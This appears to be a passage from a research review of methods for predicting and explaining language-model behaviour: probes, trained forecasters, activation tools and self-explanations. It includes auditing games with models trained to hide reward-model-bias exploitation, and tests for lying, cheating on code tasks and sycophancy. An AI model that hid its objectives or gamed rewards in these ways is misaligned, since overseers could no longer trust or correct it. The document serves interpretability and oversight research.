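### How much the text gives away

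*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared predictions from a model's activations with predictions from the text alone. Four models wrote 500 stories each. A language model then divided the stories into events and labelled each event by whether it changed a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. At the end of each event, linear probes predicted the labels of later events from the story-writing model's activations. The text-only predictors were the same kind of classifier, trained on a numerical summary (an embedding) of the story so far.

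The probes beat the base rate for at least the next four events in every model. They significantly beat both main text-only predictors only for the next event, by 0.04 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their success on later events may reflect only what the story so far makes likely, though without the text comparison it would have looked like evidence of planning several events ahead. A stronger text predictor might also close the gap for the next event, since summaries of just the recent text came closer to the probes in three of the four models.

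Text baselines can also be too easy to beat. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied when a model decides to act or hold back. Probes outperformed a word-based classifier modestly before the model reasoned and by a wide margin afterward. But the classifier was trained on the input text, while the later activations could also reflect the reasoning. A fairer baseline would be trained on the reasoning too.

In *Context-Answer Metamodels*, He and Jiralerspong (2026) forecast a model's activations over its answer rather than a particular behaviour. They sampled four answers from Qwen3.5 9B for each of 500,000 prompts and averaged the activations over each answer's tokens. They trained a neural network to predict the mean of these averages from the model's activations on the prompt alone. On held-out prompts from the same source, the network explained 87.4% of the variation. It explained 73.1% on WeirdChat,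 a collection of prompts that bring out unexpected behaviour, and 68.4% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, though it was trained on neither.

This is strong transfer, but another experiment suggests that much of it doesn't depend on the model's own activations. He and Jiralerspong replaced Qwen3.5's activations on the prompt with those of an older model, Qwen 2.5 7B, which contain no information about Qwen3.5's computation beyond what the prompt suggests. With 100,000 training prompts, the older model's activations explained 80.6% of the variation in Qwen3.5's answers, compared with 85.6% for Qwen3.5's own. For answers by Gemma 4, the figures were 81.9% and 84.6%. Since the older model serves as roughly a text-only predictor, the answering model's own activations add perhaps three to five percentage points. An answer's average activation probably depends heavily on its topic and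 format, which any capable language model can predict from the prompt.

He and Jiralerspong also ran behaviour probes on the forecast activations. For each of four groups of behaviours, including self-harm and deception, this predicted the behaviour better than using the prompt's activations directly, though some of the gains were small. This test was easier than the transfer test because the forecasting networks had trained on some WeirdChat prompts.

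### Training a copy of the model to forecast it

In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) copy a reasoning model and train the whole copy, with a new output stage, as a "Behavior Forecaster", rather than trying to find a readable signal. The forecaster takes one transcript (the prompt, the reasoning and the answer) and returns numerical predictions of what the original model would do in other runs.

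One forecaster predicts how often a run's answer will recur. Its target is the fraction of the other runs that give the same answer, which is (c − 1)/(n − 1) if c of all n runs give it. An answer that appears in 7 of 10 runs gets 6/9, or 0.67. The other forecaster predicts how much each part of the prompt mattered. Its target is the proportional fall in the answer's frequency when that part is removed. If the answer appears in 90% of ordinary runs and 30% of runs without one paragraph, that paragraph gets (0.9 − 0.3)/0.9, or 0.67.

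Levy and colleagues gave the same transcripts to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 and asked them for the same forecasts. They scored everyone by rank correlation, where 1 means the forecasts put the cases in exactly the right order and 0 means no relation:

| Model forecast | Forecaster | Whether the answer recurs | Which parts of the prompt mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B Think | Trained copy | 0.571 | 0.731 |
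| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.308 | 0.690 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 0.305 | 0.672 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | Trained copy | 0.740 | 0.653 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.267 | 0.522 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 0.224 | 0.417 |

The trained copies used less than a ten-thousandth of the larger models' estimated compute. For OLMo, the copy's advantage on recurring answers came mostly from RuleTaker, a set of synthetic logic problems, where it scored 0.627 and Opus scored 0.069. Opus did slightly better on factual claims from Wikipedia (0.607 against 0.580).

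There is little evidence that the copy succeeds because it shares the original's inner workings. A forecaster with the same architecture but random starting weights reached 0.477 on recurring answers, well above both frontier models. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from training on thousands of labelled transcripts, which the frontier models did not receive. The random-weight forecaster did worse than the copy on the parts of the prompt (0.534), so the copy's trained starting weights helped there. But Levy and colleagues didn't try starting from a different trained model, so this benefit may not be specific to OLMo.

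Levy and colleagues intend the forecaster to predict without explaining. It might give an answer a 40% chance of recurring without identifying what makes the answer unstable. The scores for parts of the prompt describe how the output would change, not how the network computes it, although they look more like an explanation. People often want explanations so that they can anticipate a system's behaviour, and the forecaster predicts that behaviour directly. It can also use patterns in the reasoning that mean nothing to a human reader.

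### A test with sealed data

Forecasting a choice is easier than showing that a model has considered the alternatives. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) tested whether a model's activations contain the path it doesn't take. Gemma 4 31B read a description of a small maze-like graph and chose between two branches by answering A or B. Sion used a probe on the activations just before the answer to predict which of six candidates was the second state on the branch the model was about to reject. The graphs came in pairs with different rejected branches, and the probe had to be right on both, so guessing would succeed about 2.8% of the time (1/6 × 1/6).

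On development data, the best probe scored 0.030, while a control that used simple features of the text and the model's choice scored 0.156. Sion then froze the method and opened a sealed test set once. Sion had preregistered the criterion for success, which was that the probe had to beat four baselines. On 293 pairs, the probe scored 0.020, against 0.195 for the text-and-choice control, and it failed the criterion because it beat only one of the four baselines.

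The probe compared activations with fixed representations of the state labels, and further checks showed that it couldn't reliably identify even states printed in the prompt. Its results therefore don't show that Gemma ignores the other branch. When Sion instead represented each label by its activation in the prompt, the score for the rejected state rose to about 0.69. Simpler probes predicted the model's upcoming choice with 97% to 100% accuracy.

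A probe could have achieved this result without decoding the rejected branch. Only two states appeared at that depth, one on each branch, so a probe that found the chosen state could get the other by elimination. A control that did this scored 0.818. Sion therefore built new pairs in which the rejected branch had two possible continuations, and the prompts in each pair differed only in which continuation led to a reward. Both labels came before the rules that differed, so their activations were identical within each pair. The probe passed its checks on the chosen branch, but on the rejected branch it was right 52.1% of the time, where chance is 50% (p = 0.18).

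This follow-up was exploratory and could have missed a small effect. When the differing rules came before the labels, accuracy rose to 70.3%, so the model encodes something about the rejected branch in some conditions. Sion separates three claims that such a result might support: that the activations contain information about a possible future, that the model works that future out, and that the information influences its choice. The 70.3% accuracy supports only the first, because the answer was available in the prompt and the probe could have partly assembled it.

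### Whether forecasts and faithful accounts need each other

A forecast can be accurate without a faithful account of the network. Qwen 2.5's activations predict Gemma's answers well, even though they come from a different network and so can't describe Gemma's computation.

A faithful account can also leave much of a model's behaviour unpredictable. In one of Kortukov and colleagues' examples, a model given the same harmful request twice had a 70% chance of complying after a first sentence beginning "Okay, so I need to" and a 40% chance after one beginning "Alright, so I need to". Sampling picks the opening words partly at random, so even a complete account of the network's state at the end of the prompt could give only the odds. If it gets those odds wrong, the account is wrong or incomplete.

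Interventions can show whether a forecast rests on something the model uses, and the results vary. Esakkiraja and colleagues pushed activations along the direction that predicted tool calls and flipped the behaviour in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. Jung and colleagues steered along a probe's direction and changed the share of relationship events in OLMo's stories but not in Gemma's, although the probes forecast Gemma's events at least as well. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) found that Llama 3.1 70B has easily readable representations of how uncertain its output is. Steering along them barely changed that uncertainty, but a representation of how surprising the latest token was did affect it.

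Mishra and colleagues both forecast the model's behavior with a probe and identify part of the mechanism behind it. In 20 families where the irrelevant detail had a strong effect, disabling four attention heads removed almost all of the effect, while random changes of the same size removed about 2%. This result suggests how to fix the problem, which the probe's forecast can't do. But the result covers only one type of irrelevant detail, and they haven't shown that the probe uses the output of those heads.

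A calibrated forecast may be enough for deciding whether to stop a particular response, as long as the inputs resemble the training data. When they don't, an account of the mechanism becomes more valuable, because it could indicate whether the forecast should still hold. Levy and colleagues trained forecasters on two of their three datasets and tested them on the third. For recurring answers, the correlations were 0.005 on RuleTaker and 0.242 and 0.118 on the other two. A few hundred steps of training on RuleTaker raised its correlation to 0.438, but that required labelled RuleTaker runs, and the forecaster's output alone would not have shown that it needed them.

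## Predicting how an edited prompt changes behaviour

Explanations are supposed to help people predict what a model would do if a prompt changed, which a forecast for the original prompt doesn't show. For example, saying that a model refused a request because it mentioned a weapon implies that the model would comply if the mention were removed, and researchers can test this by running the model on the edited request. An explanation has high counterfactual simulatability if it helps an observer get such predictions right. Levy and colleagues' Behavior Forecasters predicted some effects of prompt edits without explaining them.

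### Measuring whether an explanation helps

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied this test to the explanations that language models write for their own answers. GPT-4 answered "yes" when asked whether it is hard to get a BLT, a sandwich made with bacon, in Casablanca. It explained that people in Morocco rarely eat pork, for religious reasons. A reader would then expect it to answer "yes" when asked whether pork belly is hard to get there, but it answered "no". The explanation was factually correct but misleading about how GPT-4 answers such questions.

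Their procedure was:

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. Language models write related questions that the explanation might settle.
3. People read the explanation and infer how the model would answer each question, or mark it as impossible to tell.
4. The researchers put the questions to the model and compare.

This gives two scores:

precision = share of people's inferences that match the model's answers

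generality = 1 − average similarity between the questions for which people could infer an answer.

On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, precision ranged from 77% to 84% across two GPT models. Whether the model wrote the explanation before or after its answer made little difference. As a check, the researchers made a model write an explanation supporting the answer it hadn't chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%.

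Precision barely correlated (0.02) with how plausible people found an explanation. Noise in the ratings can't account for this, because different people's plausibility ratings correlated at 0.38. So training models to write explanations that people like may not make them more predictive.

A precision of 80% could still mean that the explanation was useless, because readers might have guessed just as well without it. To measure uplift, researchers test the observer both without and with the explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) does this with both people and language models as observers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, define

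gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

normalised gain = gain / (1 − accuracy without it).

If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, the gain is 5 percentage points and the normalised gain is 25%, because the observer makes a quarter fewer errors.

### Finding odd behaviours and their causes

Many tests of this kind use narrow settings, such as a prompt with a planted hint. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, wanted behaviours that arise in ordinary use, with causes that nobody chose in advance. Their pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), works as follows:

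1. The target model answers each prompt 30 times. Most prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It writes a yes-or-no question that defines the behaviour, and this question stays fixed from then on.
3. An Opus agent tests hypotheses about the cause with about 10 to 15 edits to the prompt. After each edit, the target model answers another 30 times, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 counts how often the behaviour occurs.
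4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the researchers discard investigations with low scores.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`, which returns `Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min`. The random number is at least 0 and less than 1, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma misstated the range, treating "max" as the upper limit. Renaming the parameters to "a" and "b" doesn't change what the code does, but it reduced the error to 1 of 30 responses. Other edits helped to narrow down the cause:

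| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename the parameters "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Rename them "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Rename them "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Add a comment explaining what each parameter does | 73% |
| Remove the surrounding code | 93% |

Gemma made the error more often when the names suggested limits more strongly. This is good evidence about which part of the prompt caused Gemma's error, but it doesn't identify any computation inside the network, which CHIVE isn't meant to do.

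The researchers then turn the experiments into claims, each stating that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and leave out anything in between. In the example, renaming the parameters "a" and "b" gives a true claim. Removing the surrounding code changed the rate by about 6 points, so that claim would be labelled false. The false claims are plausible because the agent had thought each edit worth testing. The labels depend only on the measured rates, so any errors in the agent's written explanation don't affect them.

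Finally, the researchers removed claims with vague mechanisms, edits that changed several things at once, and results that didn't recur when an agent repeated the edit. They also balanced the true and false claims. For Gemma, this left 1,294 of 4,433 claims. An investigation for this dataset cost about $1.90.

### Three tools and no uplift

Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a claim, and asked for the probability that the claim was true. In some runs, Opus could also make up to five calls to a tool that read the target model's activations. The tool was an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE with labelled features. They repeated the test with two other predictors. The AUROCs for claims about Gemma were:

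| What the predictor had | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two of them made Gemini considerably worse.

The researchers tried several ways to produce an uplift, and none worked. They varied the number of calls and the tokens per call, and the differences from the baseline stayed between −0.012 and +0.004. On short transcripts, they gave the predictor an NLA description of every token. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the prompts and settings for each tool. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3 8B, with and without written reasoning, and for the full set of 4,433 Gemma claims.

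The tools changed 8% to 16% of the predictor's yes-or-no answers, mostly towards predicting that the edit would have no effect. With the NLA, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so its overall accuracy fell by about 2 points. A general shift towards lower probabilities wouldn't hide an improvement in AUROC.

The NLA outputs usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never described one as causing the other. A language-model judge found an explicit causal statement for only 3 of 479 true claims, or 0.6%. When the judge read the descriptions of every token, instead of only those the predictor had chosen, the figure was still 1.2%.

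The judge found weaker clues more often, with at least one for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. But adding these clues to the transcript-only predictions improved AUROC by only 0.001, so they mostly repeated information already in the transcript. The claims were about interventions, but the descriptions offered associations, which are one rung lower on Pearl's ladder.

A plausible association can mislead the predictor. In one example, a user asked about the goals that streamers set on the video site Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma called a tool with the channel "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly lowered its probability that changing the default would matter, from 0.56 to 0.32.

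The NLA helped in another case, where Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The edit added a requirement that the chatbot reply in natural language. The NLA's descriptions gave no sign that Gemma distinguished models that can generate text from those that can't, so the predictor correctly lowered its probability that the edit would matter from 0.50 to 0.25.

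### How far the null result extends

Karvonen and colleagues allowed only tools that read activations. They ruled out editing the prompt because that would run the experiment the predictor was supposed to forecast, and ruled out steering and activation patching because these come close to doing the same. The result therefore doesn't apply to interventions.

Nobody knows the highest score a predictor could achieve, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit. The AUROC of 0.81 achieved from the transcript alone could in principle be improved, but possibly not by much in practice. The activations may also lack the causal information, in which case a tool would need to examine the weights or circuits. Alternatively, the activations may contain the information, and the tools may need better training to extract it.

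Predicting the effect of an edit is also a proxy task, since anyone who can run the model can test the edit directly. Tools matter most for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested changed the model's behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues think failure on the proxy is a bad sign for these harder cases. I think it is a weaker sign than they suggest, because every cause in the dataset was proposed by an agent that read the text, which favours a predictor that also reads the text. A tool might do relatively better when the cause isn't visible in the text, but the experiment gives no evidence that it would.

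Karvonen and colleagues checked four cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used an NLA to explain odd behaviour. They described each behaviour, without its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses. For every case and both models, the first three guesses included the cause that the NLA had suggested in at least 6 of 10 attempts. The people who wrote the descriptions already knew the answers, which may have made guessing easier. But if a good model can usually list the right cause from the behaviour alone, researchers mainly need help choosing from the list, and defenders of these tools often say that the tools are for suggesting hypotheses, not for deciding between them.

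### Audits of planted behaviours

Researchers have reported better results from auditing games, in which they train a model to have a hidden behaviour and measure whether a tool helps an investigator discover it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such model, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) evaluates auditing methods on models with hidden behaviours. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the kinds of tool that failed in CHIVE have clearly helped investigators in games like these.

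Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested an NLA on the model from Marks and colleagues, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. This version had been trained on invented documents about an Oxford study of reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. The fictional study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to hide this. An investigating agent succeeds if it discovers that the model knows its odd behaviours exploit these biases.

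Agents with an NLA could succeed without seeing any of the training data. In a typical case, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and found an NLA description of the chocolate as an instance of known reward-model biases. The NLA also helped agents that could search all the training data. SAEs trained on ordinary text didn't reliably help, because they had features for individual biases but not for the idea that connected them.

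Several details limit what this success shows:

- The NLA began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the invented study.
- It worked only at a suitable layer. NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through the network mentioned individual biases but never reward models.
- It helped agents find the root cause but not significantly more of the individual behaviours.
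- Agents that could search only the documents from the first stage of training usually found the study quickly, and the NLA didn't help them.
- The researchers extended an earlier grading rubric to credit evidence from the model's internals, after judging that it had undervalued such reports.

A planted behaviour may be easier to detect because it can leave traces in the activations that the prompt doesn't explain. For example, one successful strategy for finding a secret word that a model was trained to hide is to read which concepts are active just before the model replies and flag any that don't appear in the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues cite *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder and colleagues, 2026) for the general point that training on a narrow topic leaves such traces.

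This strategy fails for a natural behaviour like the `randomNum` error. The names "max" and "min" are in the prompt, so finding them in the activations is unsurprising. The investigator needs to know whether those names caused the mistake. Unlike an auditing game, which can reward a tool for showing that something is present, CHIVE rewards it only for information about what the model uses.

Results also vary between models with planted behaviour. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that how easy such a model is to interpret depends strongly on how researchers trained it. For example, mixing the planted material with a lot of ordinary data might make its traces harder to notice. Success with one of these models is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on another, and even weaker evidence that it will work on behaviour nobody planted.

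Many safety researchers worry about hidden motives that arise during ordinary training, which neither kind of test covers. Like a planted motive, such a motive might not appear in the prompt, but it might also lack the traces that narrow training leaves.

### Models' own explanations

The simplest way to get an explanation of a model's answer is to ask the model. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on seven datasets, including medical records, employee records and moral dilemmas. For example, a model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. Five other language models then predicted, with and without the explanation, how it would answer for another real patient whose record differed in at most two details.

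The explanations raised accuracy for every model tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11% to 37%. The average normalised gain ranged from 6% on the moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes records. Models sometimes give different answers to the same question, so even perfect explanations couldn't have removed every error. For Gemma 3 27B, the researchers estimated the highest possible normalised gain at 91%, and its explanations achieved 35%.

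About 6% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that it avoided intervening when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

The average gain doesn't show that the explanations were faithful, because any sensible account of an answer might help a predictor. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer:

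| Model family | Normalised gain, own explanation | Normalised gain, another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanation was better than another model's in every family, by about 2 to 4 percentage points. But the other model's explanation still gave 88% to 95% as much benefit, so most of the benefit probably comes from reasons that many models would give for the same answer.

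Karvonen and colleagues tested five predictors, from Gemma 3 12B to Opus 4.8, and found that ordinary self-explanations did not improve predictions on CHIVE claims. They also used the results of CHIVE investigations to train models to explain their own behaviour. The new explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained specific, confident claims that were often wrong.

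The tasks probably account for much of the difference. A patient's record has only a handful of entries, so an explanation that names the two or three most important ones rules out many possibilities. CHIVE transcripts can be long, many of the behaviours are mistakes the model doesn't identify as such, and an explanation may not mention the edited detail.

A model's written reasoning can be wrong in the same way. Qwen3 8B had to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, and its reasoning attributed the choice to the show's popularity. But the show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

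### Do models know things about themselves that others can't?

Mayne and colleagues attribute the advantage of self-explanations to privileged access, meaning information about a model's internal state that the model can use but an outside observer can't. The standard test trains two models on the same data about one of them. If that model then predicts its own behaviour better than the other model predicts it, it may have privileged access.

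Karvonen and colleagues ran this test with Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model learned from 23,944 claims about itself, and a separate copy learned from the same number of claims about the other model. All four trained models came close to Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts without this training. But neither Qwen nor Llama predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did.

Transluce, an AI research lab, reports a large advantage in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026). The lab gave Qwen3.6 27B a new role, the observer, which answers questions about the assistant in the third person. The observer shares the assistant's weights, so it can use the activations the model computed while producing the assistant's response.

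The observer learned from about 45,000 questions and answers. Half of them asked what the assistant would do on a given prompt. The rest asked about responses that the assistant had written under a hidden instruction, such as to adopt a persona. The researchers then tested it on five other tasks:

- whether the user's opinion had changed the assistant's moral judgement;
- whether the assistant had lied when the user stated a harmful purpose;
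- whether it was cheating on a programming task;
- whether it had lied about being human or about running code;
- whether an unrelated moral consideration would shift its numerical estimates.

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| The same kind of training, given to the assistant itself | 0.877 |
| Assistant trained for honesty in general | 0.864 |
| GLM-5.3 reading the transcript | 0.828 |
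| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the ordinary assistant | 0.776 |
| Inkling-Small, trained on the observer's data | 0.684 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, trained on the observer's data | 0.647 |

Transluce takes the gap between the observer and the last two rows as evidence of privileged access. Both models are larger than Qwen and learned from the same data, but they couldn't use Qwen's activations. (An appendix gives the best mean for Inkling-Small as 0.663.)

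This comparison is less convincing than it looks, because both models also did much worse than GLM-5.3, which had no access to Qwen's activations and no training on Qwen's behaviour. The problem is clearest in the test on lies about being human or running code, where GLM-5.3 scored 0.995, Inkling-Small at most 0.627 and Nemotron at most 0.599. In one example, the assistant says that it is a "flesh-and-blood player" of an online game, which a reader can recognise as a lie without access to activations. The two models probably learned the observer's task badly, or the unfamiliar format harmed their answers, so their scores don't show what a competent outsider could have learned from the data.

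The observer's lead over GLM-5.3 is more informative. The observer's largest gains were in predicting the influence of users' opinions and of moral considerations, where the text reveals least. But as with Levy and colleagues' forecasters, much of the advantage may come from training. The observer had been trained on tens of thousands of examples of Qwen's behaviour, and GLM-5.3 had not, so the observer could have learned patterns in Qwen's behaviour without reading its internal state. Transluce acknowledges that its experiments can't show whether the observer reports internal states or only models the assistant's behaviour.

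The designs also differ in ways that affect what each result can show:

| | Karvonen and colleagues | Mayne and colleagues | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the observer predicts | Whether an edit changes a behaviour | The answer for a similar case | Mostly whether a response was dishonest or influenced |
| Training about the target model | On the same kind of question as the test | None | On different questions from the test |
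| Comparison | Two models, each as insider and outsider | A model's own explanation against another model's | One insider against two larger outsiders |
| Advantage for the insider | None found | About 2 to 4 points of normalised gain | 0.22 to 0.26 AUROC |

The design used by Karvonen and colleagues is the fairest because each model serves as both insider and outsider. If Llama were better at learning the task, it would do better on claims about both models, so researchers could distinguish that advantage from self-knowledge. In Transluce's design, Qwen is always the insider, so weaker outsiders would produce the same result as privileged access.

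But the null result in CHIVE may not hold for larger models or more training. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that both models might first have to learn the target's general behaviour, and that any advantage from privileged access might appear only after that. They also point out that Li and colleagues, using the same pair of models, found privileged access in the simpler task of predicting the effect of a planted hint.

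These results support at most a small advantage for the insider. The best evidence for one is the comparison by Mayne and colleagues, which was consistent across five families. Even that advantage needn't involve a model inspecting its own state. Training that makes a model give a lot of weight to cholesterol may also make it more likely to mention cholesterol when it explains a diagnosis.

One of Transluce's tests does suggest that reading activations can improve prediction. Each method received only a user's prompt and had to choose the best description of the response Qwen would write. The activation oracle was right 71% of the time, the observer 63% and GLM-5.3 48%. Two factors may explain the apparent conflict with the null result in CHIVE. The oracle's training had included predicting Qwen's responses, so it may also have learned how Qwen tends to respond. The task was also easier for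 a tool that reads activations, because it required predicting what Qwen would do, not which part of the prompt would cause it.

Researchers could separate self-knowledge from knowledge of habits by changing a model's activations without changing the text, for example by adding the direction for a concept. An outsider that sees only the transcript would have no evidence of the change, however well it knew the model's habits. If the observer could still identify the concept before it affected anything the assistant wrote, the information would have to come from the activations.
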